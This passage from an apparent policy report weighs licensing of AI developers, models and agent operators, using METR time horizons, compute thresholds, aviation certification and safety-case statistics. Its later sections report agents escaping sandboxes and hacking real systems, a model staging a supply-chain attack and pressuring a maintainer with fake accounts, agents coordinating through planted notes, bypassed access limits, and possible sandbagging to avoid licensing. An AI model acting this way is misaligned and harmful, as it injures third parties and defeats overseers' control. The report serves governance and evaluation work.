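The best models have improved quickly on this measure. After o3's 110 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. An update published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer tasks and is the source of the work-week figure. Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. A legal threshold that only the best model crosses this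 December could cover cheap, ordinary models by next December.

The time horizon is a poor test of autonomy, though, because it measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, which mixes autonomy with intelligence. METR warns that the horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own, and agents usually finish their tasks several times faster than people do. A company could sell one model in two versions, with and without human approval of each step, and METR's figure for the model would be the same for both.

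The number is also too imprecise for a yes-or-no decision. If Congress required a license at eight hours, the estimate for Opus 4.5 would fall below the line and the estimate for Opus 4.6 above it. But in a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) stressed that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Both intervals include eight hours, so either classification could be challenged.

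Some of the uncertainty comes from the measurements of how long people took to complete the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons of individual models were much less stable. If the people in METR's sample were systematically fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at ten hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from about four to 23 hours. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a licensing office, which needs the figure for one model, than for forecasters, who mostly need the trend.

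Several tiers set at equal multiples of time would also be uneven in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A statute would also have to name the tasks that count. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to work a computer by sight than when it writes software. In the November update, one task that depends on judgment had models design new evaluations for METR to use, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations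 were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal horizons as roughly 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

An agent needs less reliability to be dangerous than to be useful at work, so one that can reliably complete only short tasks in real work may still be dangerous if misused. An employer needs the agent to succeed nearly every time, but someone using it to break into a computer network can run it a hundred times and needs only one success.

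A long horizon is good publicity now, but if it triggered a license, a developer would benefit from a short one and might train its model to do badly on tasks like METR's. To rule this out, the evaluator must show that the model can't do better than its score. METR could not show this for Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found no upper limit to the model's abilities.

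### Training compute as a substitute

A threshold based on training compute avoids most of these disputes, since nobody has to define an expert and a model cannot lower the figure by deliberately underperforming on tests. However, a fixed threshold goes out of date because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

Aguirre noted in March 2025 that no existing system had used as much compute as the tier 4 limit allows. But he cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed the same path, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would in two and a half years take 10^26, the threshold in the California and New York laws. Aguirre accepts that a fixed limit would not stay useful for long in that case, and would let an international agency lower it.

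Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models such as o3 do better when they use more computation on a question, which is one argument for the separate limit on operating speed. But that limit looks badly placed. By Aguirre's own rough estimate, o3 would have needed around 10^20 FLOP per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person. That is the tier 4 limit, so a model that the institute put in tier 2 would have been on the edge of prohibition at that speed.

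Two honest companies could report very different totals of training compute for similar models if they used different counting rules. For example, a company can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and report only the small model's training run. Aguirre's accounting rules would add the large model's training to the total, along with fine-tuning and data preparation, but would leave out discarded trial models.

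Compute is still useful as a first screen. Aguirre proposes that developers report every model above 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. A threshold this low would cover many harmless models, but the burden is small if developers only have to file a report. The screen would miss narrow systems, since AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and a dangerous virology model might use just as little. For general models, the agency could then test what each one does when it has good tools and no one approving its steps, and use the result to decide whether to require a license to deploy it. A license to train would still have to be based on the developer's forecast.

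## Who or what would hold the license

Suppose a licensed AI lab sells access to its best model. A startup fine-tunes the model by training it further on purchase orders and supplier contracts, and connects it to email, suppliers' websites and a payment account. A retailer runs the resulting agent to buy stock for its shops. The agent finds a supplier's login page that still uses the factory password, logs in, and copies the prices that the retailer's competitors pay.

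A statute could require a license for the developer as a company, for each model, or for the operator, meaning whoever runs an agent.

### How aviation divides the job

Aviation law licenses nearly everything separately. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Certification* page describes three approvals for aircraft. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design. A production certificate lets a manufacturer build aircraft to that design, once the FAA is satisfied with the company's staff, facilities and quality system. An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft, and the aircraft's registered owner applies for it.

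An airline needs its own certificate under the *Certification* rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Its operations specifications list the kinds of flying it may do. The airline must run a safety management system and display its name or certificate number so that it is readable from the ground. The FAA also certifies pilots, as Aero Corner's *What is an FAA Type Certificate?* notes. After a crash, the agency can act on the certificate held by whichever party was at fault.

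A model license resembles an aircraft's type certificate, and an operator license resembles an airline's operating certificate. A developer license is closest to an aircraft manufacturer's production certificate, since both depend on how a company works.

Copies of a model differ from aircraft in ways that matter for licensing. Each aircraft needs its own certificate because it may leave the factory with a defect or wear out. A copy of a model is exact and does not wear out, so inspecting every copy would add little. But copies diverge once people give them different instructions and tools, and they have no equivalent of a tail number to identify them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) says that agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. If the retailer's agent had started twenty copies of itself to compare prices, the one that broke in might have been gone by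 the next morning.

The FAA can test an aircraft for soundness and its pilot for judgment separately because the plane does not choose its destination. An AI agent's judgment comes from the model, so approving a highly autonomous model is partly like approving an aircraft design and partly like licensing a pilot. But a startup can change the model's judgment overnight by retraining it.

In the example, the requirements would fall on different companies:

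| Design | Lab | Startup | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer license | A license for the whole company | Nothing, unless it becomes a large developer itself | Nothing |
| Model license | Approval of the original model | Approval of the fine-tune and new tools, if they count as a major change | Nothing, or a duty to check that the model has approval |
| Operator license | Nothing, except for agents it runs itself | Nothing, unless it runs the agent on the retailer's behalf | A license to run a purchasing agent within set limits |

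### Licensing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the best-known case for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They focus on which developers the rules should cover, and take no position on whether the rules should be as light as disclosure or as strict as the operating licenses and constant inspections of nuclear power. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This would suit a licensing regime, because a company knows its budget before it trains anything and could apply in time.

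Part of their argument is that model thresholds miss some of the models they are meant to cover. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A threshold based on dangerous behavior would have a worse side effect, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for that behavior.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a lab's safety systems. A lab might have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. By contrast, a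 drug that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

An incident from July 2026 supports the case for licensing developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's follow-up investigation found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it. OpenAI was still testing the models, so a license required only for release would not have applied. A developer license could have set conditions on how the company isolates its tests.

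Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good answer to the objection that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Evasion would also be easy to spot because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

They admit they don't have a very good answer to another objection. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a licensing rule that applies only to big spenders won't cover the companies that build those models. For example, a company that spent $200 million imitating a leading model would not need a license.

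A developer license also gives little assurance that any particular product is safe, because a company with excellent security and diligent testers can still release a model that breaks into websites. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report regularly on new capabilities, and on any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not the company calls the result a new model. A licensing authority could go further and require approval for such decisions, but it would then be judging models again, and companies would argue about which decisions are major.

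### Licensing the model

Under a model license, the authority examines what a particular model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. Each new model needs a new application, but "new" is hard to define because labs often make models by fine-tuning or combining older ones.

In aviation, the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on any characteristic relevant to airworthiness. The FAA may approve a minor change by an agreed method before receiving any data. For a major change, the applicant must submit data and show that the affected areas comply with the rules. If the change is so extensive that the design needs a substantially complete investigation, the company must apply for a new certificate, under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*. A company in the startup's position, making a major change to someone else's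 design, needs a supplemental certificate under the eCFR's *Requirement for supplemental type certificate*.

The startup's fine-tune is hard to classify. An aircraft engineer can work out how a heavier door affects balance, but a little extra training can change a model in ways that nobody planned. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on insecure computer code. It learned to write such code, but it also began advising users unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. The size of a fine-tune is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and the "areas affected" may be the whole model. The startup might have to repeat most of the lab's tests, perhaps without the lab's staff or records.

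Adding tools doesn't change a model's weights, so a license tied to the weights would still be valid after the startup connected the model to a payment account. Under the FAA's rules, a change automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. An AI license could work similarly by recording its assumptions, for example that the model only drafts text or that a person approves every payment. Adding the payment account would then require fresh approval, but adding a calculator would not.

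The number of versions could overwhelm an authority. If a lab had 2,000 business customers and each fine-tuned its model once a month, the authority would face 24,000 decisions a year from that lab alone. The authority could copy the FAA's treatment of minor changes. It would agree on a set of tests with the lab, the lab would run them on every fine-tune made on its own servers, and the authority would review only the versions that failed. This would not work for published weights, which anyone can alter in private. Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise the possibility of a model that keeps learning after release. The arrangement would fail for that model too, because it would have no fixed version to approve.

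Hadfield proposes a lighter scheme for frontier models. Developers would register each model and confidentially tell the government how they trained it, how they tested it and what risks they know of, but the model would not have to pass any test. As with a license, business customers would be prohibited from using a model without registration, and the government could suspend a registration to halt the model's use. Customers who failed to check that a model was registered would face penalties. The retailer's software might have to check the register every time it called the model.

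### Licensing the operator

An operator license would go to the retailer. The authority would examine which accounts the agent can use, how much it can spend, who supervises it and what records it keeps. The retailer would have to apply again if it moved the agent from buying stock to hiring staff. An airline likewise needs new authorization for a new kind of operation, and often has to complete proving tests first.

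Licensing the companies that run agents would miss dangers built into the model during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users can seldom detect these dangers and may be among the victims. They also warn that rules for users apply very widely. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which an employer might have needed an impact assessment merely to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Licensing every company that runs an agent would be a far larger task than licensing five to ten labs.

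An authority could narrow its task by focusing on the most autonomous agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents into five levels by what the user does. It treats autonomy as a design choice, so the same model could run at any level. The essay uses "operator" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a user who directs the work.

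| Level | User's role | How the purchasing agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee does the buying and asks the agent for help, such as a comparison of two quotes |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the work, and the employee can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and places orders, and asks the employee about preferences such as price against quality |
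| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the employee only when it gets stuck or an order needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the employee can only read its logs or shut it off |

The essay proposes "autonomy certificates", which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. The startup that developed the agent would submit a working copy and an "autonomy case", with evidence and arguments that the agent stays within the claimed level. An outside body such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A change to the agent's specifications or environment would require renewal, though minor updates could go through faster.

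The certificate goes to the startup but depends on what the retailer does. If the retailer connected the agent to its payroll system, the environment would change and the certificate might no longer be valid. A statute based on these certificates would need to prohibit the retailer from running an agent above its certified level. The essay does not propose that prohibition, so its certificates are not yet licenses.

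The levels also guarantee less human control than they seem to. The essay's "user" can be another AI system, so a level 4 agent might get its approvals from software. The essay acknowledges that human approvers may stop reading what they approve.

The proposed test also has a flaw. Testers first run the agent without help and rate it level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise they add user involvement, one level at a time, until it succeeds. An incompetent agent that never asks permission would fail the first round and be rated below level 5, even though nobody supervises it. If that agent can spend money, a regulator should worry about it more than about most agents.

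Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 for agents and their operators would require registration rather than a license. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft released in June, covers agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Anyone who operates or offers such an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent used a platform's interface for agents. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complies, and the agency or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could later deregister a provider whose agents failed to meet their duties, which include keeping real-time records and acting with reasonable care.

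Warner's draft is mainly about competition, and most of those duties protect the agent's user. If the purchasing agent bought stock on a giant online marketplace, the retailer would probably have to register, or the startup would have to if it ran the agent as a service. Neither would have to register if the agent bought only from small wholesalers' websites.

Hadfield would cover more agents, with a public register that ties each one to a person or company that others can sue. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, so an agent whose registration was revoked would quickly lose its commercial value. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes a two-tier proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it can use and its level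 of autonomy, and offers legal protections in return. None of these plans would test the retailer's competence before it started using the agent.

### Who would answer for the break-in

A license determines who answers to the authority, but not, by itself, who compensates the supplier. With a developer license, the authority could act against the lab for poor practices, such as never testing whether the model would break into websites. With a model license, investigators could test the lab's version and the startup's version in the same situation. If only the startup's version broke in, the fine-tune or the new tools would be the likely cause, and the startup would be answerable. With an operator license, the retailer would answer for running the agent on suppliers' websites without enough supervision.

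Existing law covers some of this. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that companies are responsible for what their agents do, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. But the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm says hacking law fits agents poorly, because the main federal statute requires a person to gain access intentionally. The retailer intended only to buy cheaply. A license could fill that gap by making its holder responsible for the agent's break-ins, whatever the holder intended.

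Arbel and colleagues instead propose "algorithmic corporations", owned by people and run by AI systems. Such a corporation could hold property and be a defendant in court, and its official actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to its owners. The certificate seems better suited to contracts than to break-ins, because an agent committing a break-in has no reason to attach it.

### Combining the three

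Licensing only developers and operators would leave nobody to examine the startup's changes. Licensing models and operators would cover the purchasing agent from the lab to the retailer, but not a lab's security against theft. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack only if the rules extended to agents that a developer runs in its own tests.

Requiring all three would close most of these gaps, but it would triple the paperwork and let each company blame another. The retailer could say it bought an approved agent, the startup that it built on an approved model, and the lab that its approval assumed a person would authorize every login. Recording the assumptions behind each approval would help settle such disputes, if each company had to pass them on to the next and show that it had followed them.

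A better combination would put the heaviest requirements on the smallest group. The few frontier labs would hold developer licenses and need approval for each large gain in capability. The startup would need supplemental approval only for changes that broke the lab's stated assumptions. Its payment account and outside logins would probably break them. The retailer would register as the responsible operator and accept liability for the agent. Operators would need their own license only for level 5 agents that could do serious harm.

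The weak point of this combination is the spending threshold for developers. A developer that spent less than the threshold could release a model with the same abilities as the lab's without the license or the approvals attached to it. To cover that model, the statute would need a second trigger based on what a model can do, and the authority would again have to measure autonomy and generality.

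## What an applicant would have to prove

Any applicant would have to give the authority evidence before receiving a license. Capability tests measure what the system could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Safeguard tests measure how well its protections withstand attack. A safety case is an argument, based on these results, that the risk stays below a limit set by the authority. For systems in the top tier, the Future of Life Institute would also require a formal proof that people can control them.

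### What the system could do

Cyberattack is the easiest danger to test, because a break-in either works or fails. Evaluators hide a piece of data on a practice network and tell the model to get it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The institute also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

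Such scores depend on how much computing power the agent may use on each task. Evaluators usually cap this amount, and UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changes the measured capability. An applicant could test under a low cap and truthfully report low capability, so the authority would have to set the cap itself. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the transcripts to learn what a score means.

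Biology is harder to test because evaluators can't let a model help make a pathogen to see whether it spreads. They use substitutes, such as expert-level questions and harmless laboratory work that novices attempt with and without the model's help. In October 2026 UK AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to those tools protects much less than it seems to. None of these substitutes directly shows how much a model would help with a weapon, so the authority would have to judge for itself how well the results predict that.

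Evaluators test whether a system could act outside its developer's control by measuring the separate skills it would need. UK AISI's RepliBench measures the abilities a system would need to copy itself, the danger Altman raised in 2023. Its SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The institute also put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

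Developers test whether a model can automate AI research by giving it assigned programming tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tasks included training a language model, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move, and writing a compiler. Anthropic also surveyed its staff about using the model. The survey may be the better evidence, because real research projects last for weeks and involve choosing the problem.

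A high score in any of these areas can't decide an application by itself, so the developer of a capable model has to show that its protections work. A model that finds security holes for a bank's defenders can also find them for thieves, so a rule that licensed only harmless models would exclude some of the most useful ones.

### Whether the protections hold

Evaluators usually turn safeguards off to measure capability, then turn them back on and have testers play the attacker to measure what an attacker could still get. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitors that watch what an agent does.

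Attackers usually succeed eventually. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If applicants had to show that no attack succeeded, every honest applicant would fail, and one that hired mediocre attackers would pass. The authority could instead set thresholds for how many hours a skilled team needs to break the system, how much dangerous help the team gets, and how soon the developer notices. But a new automated technique can cut a hundred hours of work to one, so a passing result may become outdated before the license expires.

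A developer that publishes its model's weights needs a different test, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. One protection that remains after release is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI found this filtering effective for open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. The applicant would have to let testers fine-tune the model before measuring what it can do.

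### From test results to a safety case

Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how an AI developer could write one, and sorts the possible arguments into four types. An inability argument is that the system cannot cause a catastrophe. A control argument is that the system could cause one, but outside measures would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause one even though it could. A deference argument, meant for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned credibility.

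The order matters because the easier arguments stop working as models improve. Mythos Preview's record on the simulated network makes it hard to argue inability in cybersecurity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) judged that developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases, but that safety cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs.

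Companies and governments quickly took up the idea of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, and that UK AISI researchers have written templates for inability and control arguments.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a license application. It argued that the company's models in summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. But Anthropic (2025) confined the argument to harm caused largely by the model, and a licensing authority would also need an argument covering deliberate misuse by people.

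In April 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar document for Mythos Preview, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It blacked out parts of the public version, planned to show the missing text to some outside reviewers, and asked them to say whether the cuts were appropriate. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the document to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers of the first version could have thought the evidence was much stronger than it was. Anthropic made the correction voluntarily, but an applicant waiting for a license would have less reason to do so.

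Governments have tested for the same danger. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of it. An applicant could cite that result in a safety case, but only for the models and situations tested.

### A small safety case for the purchasing agent

Suppose the authority requires the agent that buys stock for a retailer to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking into someone else's computer in any one job. The applicant can't argue that the agent is unable to break in, because logging in with a factory password takes no skill. The applicant claims instead that the agent rarely tries, and that the controls around it nearly always stop it when it does.

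| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Where a reviewer would push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to break in during fewer than 1 job in 1,000 | 3,000 simulated jobs with no attempt | The simulated jobs resemble real ones | How many of the simulated suppliers had left a factory password in place? |
| The controls miss fewer than 1 attempt in 100 | 300 staged break-ins, all of which the login filter or the monitor blocked | The staged break-ins resemble the agent's own attempts | Did the testers attack the whole system or one component? |

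Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 100 gives 1 in 100,000, so the applicant just meets the limit.

A good reviewer would question the multiplication most. Testers who stage a break-in know that they are doing something forbidden, and the monitor learns to spot that. An agent that has wrongly concluded that the login is allowed will leave a record that looks much more innocent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from one of Anthropic's own tests. Mythos 5 justified an attack with invalid reasoning, and the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed it because the reasoning made the attack look acceptable. If the purchasing agent's monitor misses most attempts of this sort, the risk could be close to 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit, even if every figure in the table is accurate.

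### How many clean trials a limit requires

The figures in the table come from a standard piece of statistics. If an agent fails in a fraction p of its jobs, and the jobs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no failures, 300 trials support a limit of 1 in 100, 3,000 support 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million support 1 in a million. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1 in a million limit to about 4.7 million.

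Proving a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 directly would take 300,000 jobs without a failure. The safety case reached the same figure with 3,300 trials, but only on the assumption that the probabilities in its two sub-claims can be multiplied.

Running three million trials is feasible if each takes an hour, since ten thousand copies of the agent would finish in under two weeks. If each trial takes a week, the same ten thousand copies would need almost six years, and the model would be obsolete by then. The authority also has to decide whether a limit of one break-in per million jobs is strict enough. At that rate, an agent that does ten million jobs a day would cause about ten break-ins daily.

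A bigger problem with the formula is that trials of an agent are not independent. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) reports that UK AISI ran 122 attempts at two simulated networks with seven models in late July 2026, and found unsanctioned actions in ten of the attempts. During these runs, Mythos 5 left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents taking the test, with instructions for reusing accounts and tools it had set up. Later agents found and followed the instructions, according to TechSpot, so one bad run made others more likely.

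Better isolation would stop agents from passing notes, but every copy would still have the same weights, and so the same blind spots. An applicant could run 100 scenarios 30,000 times each and report three million clean trials. Those trials would be strong evidence about the 100 scenarios. But for a situation the testers didn't think of, the sample size is closer to 100, and 3/n gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

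Trials are also unrepresentative. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched real coding sessions for agents that weakened the review of their own work without permission. In 3,671 sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce, the rate of severe cases rounded to 0.0%. If there were none, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.08%. In 4,990 sessions from a public dataset, the rate was 1.9%, more than twenty times that bound. The two sets differ in their users and mix of models, so a developer that tested only in its own offices could report the low figure in good faith.

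Anthropic's own records differ even more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company searched 481 million transcripts for cases like those it had disclosed in July, in which Claude attacked real systems during tests, and found only the four incidents it already knew about. That is one incident per 120 million transcripts. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in UK AISI's July tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An applicant would surely prefer the first figure, but most of those transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone, while UK AISI had told Mythos 5 to hack and given it access to the open internet.

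One remedy is to copy real use more closely. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, takes real conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, and has the new model respond in place of the old one. This helps with tasks people already give models, but it can't cover those that customers will invent once a better agent exists. A company applying for its first license also has no earlier conversations to replay.

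### Formal proof as a condition

Formal verification would avoid sampling. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do and prove that it does this in every possible run, and a computer checks each step. In 2009 an Australian team did this for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Researchers have also proved narrow facts about small neural networks, for example that no tiny change to a particular image will change the label the network gives it.

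The applicant could use the method on the ordinary software around the purchasing agent. It could prove that the payment program never sends more than $5,000 without a signed approval, or that the login filter rejects every address missing from a list. Such proofs would be worth requiring because they hold however the model behaves, and they would replace part of the evidence from 300 staged break-ins with near certainty.

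The institute's tier 3 condition covers the behavior of the whole system, including controllability and robustness to malicious use. The applicant needs a proof for only one program and can design that program to make the proof easier. This weakens the common objection that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it has such properties.

Defining the terms is a more serious difficulty. To prove that the agent never breaks into a computer, someone must first define a break-in in terms of what the agent receives and sends. Sending a username and password to a supplier's website is a normal login if the supplier issued them and a crime if the agent guessed them. The text is the same in both cases, and the program may not contain the facts that distinguish them. "Malicious use" depends on what the user intends. A definition of "controllable" has to cover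 an operator who could press the stop button but doesn't, because the agent's report was misleading. If proofs were easier to write, companies could verify much more software, but they would still lack these definitions.

A valid proof can also rest on a false assumption. In Anthropic's July incidents, a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. A perfect proof of the sandbox's code would not have helped if somebody had set up the sandbox wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later check that found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

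A statute could sensibly require proofs for the software that enforces an agent's limits. If it required them for the agent's conduct in the world, nobody could qualify. If Congress wants to ban such systems, it should vote on a ban rather than create a license that the authority can never issue.

### How well tests have predicted conduct

UK AISI's July tests provided an accidental check on whether a model behaves as it says it will. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with the open internet available and some safety filters off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that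 no real-world harm resulted.

In October the institute published its study of why this happened. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped it. They took the work summary the model was using just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools, so that nobody could get hurt. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

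An authority should therefore not count a model's answers about what it would do as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in most of the other models they tried, though the gap was smaller. An applicant would have to submit records of the agent doing long, difficult work, which cost far more to produce and read than a questionnaire.

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%, and two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never tried. Models often recognize simulations and tests, which may have raised some of these rates and lowered others. The researchers therefore could not be confident that safer training explained the newer Anthropic models' better results.

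GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 would both pass a test that counted only delivered attacks, but they held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, and it sometimes developed and tested an attack before giving up. It might have delivered one on an easier network. The test should therefore also count attacks that a model prepares but doesn't deliver. Only Opus 5.5 had no failures by that measure, and even zero failures in 100 scenarios can't rule out a 3% failure rate in new ones.

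Smaller breaches are harder to score. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less serious than the July attacks.

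The capability tests would have missed most of this, since shortening a link takes no dangerous skill. A pass mark of zero breaches would probably keep every current agent off the market. A mark that ignored breaches without damage would let lucky agents pass, because the trick that reaches a paid database on one website could reach medical records on another. A better standard would limit how often an agent gets around a restriction it knows about, whatever the damage, and set a far lower limit for attacks on other people's systems.

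Both incidents have made testing safer but less realistic. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. UK AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. These restrictions were right, but future applicants will have to show good conduct on imitation websites, when the October failures happened on real ones.

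Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. An authority can't correct for errors in both directions by adding a safety margin, because a stricter pass mark would keep out some agents that behave well with customers and still admit some that don't. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it".

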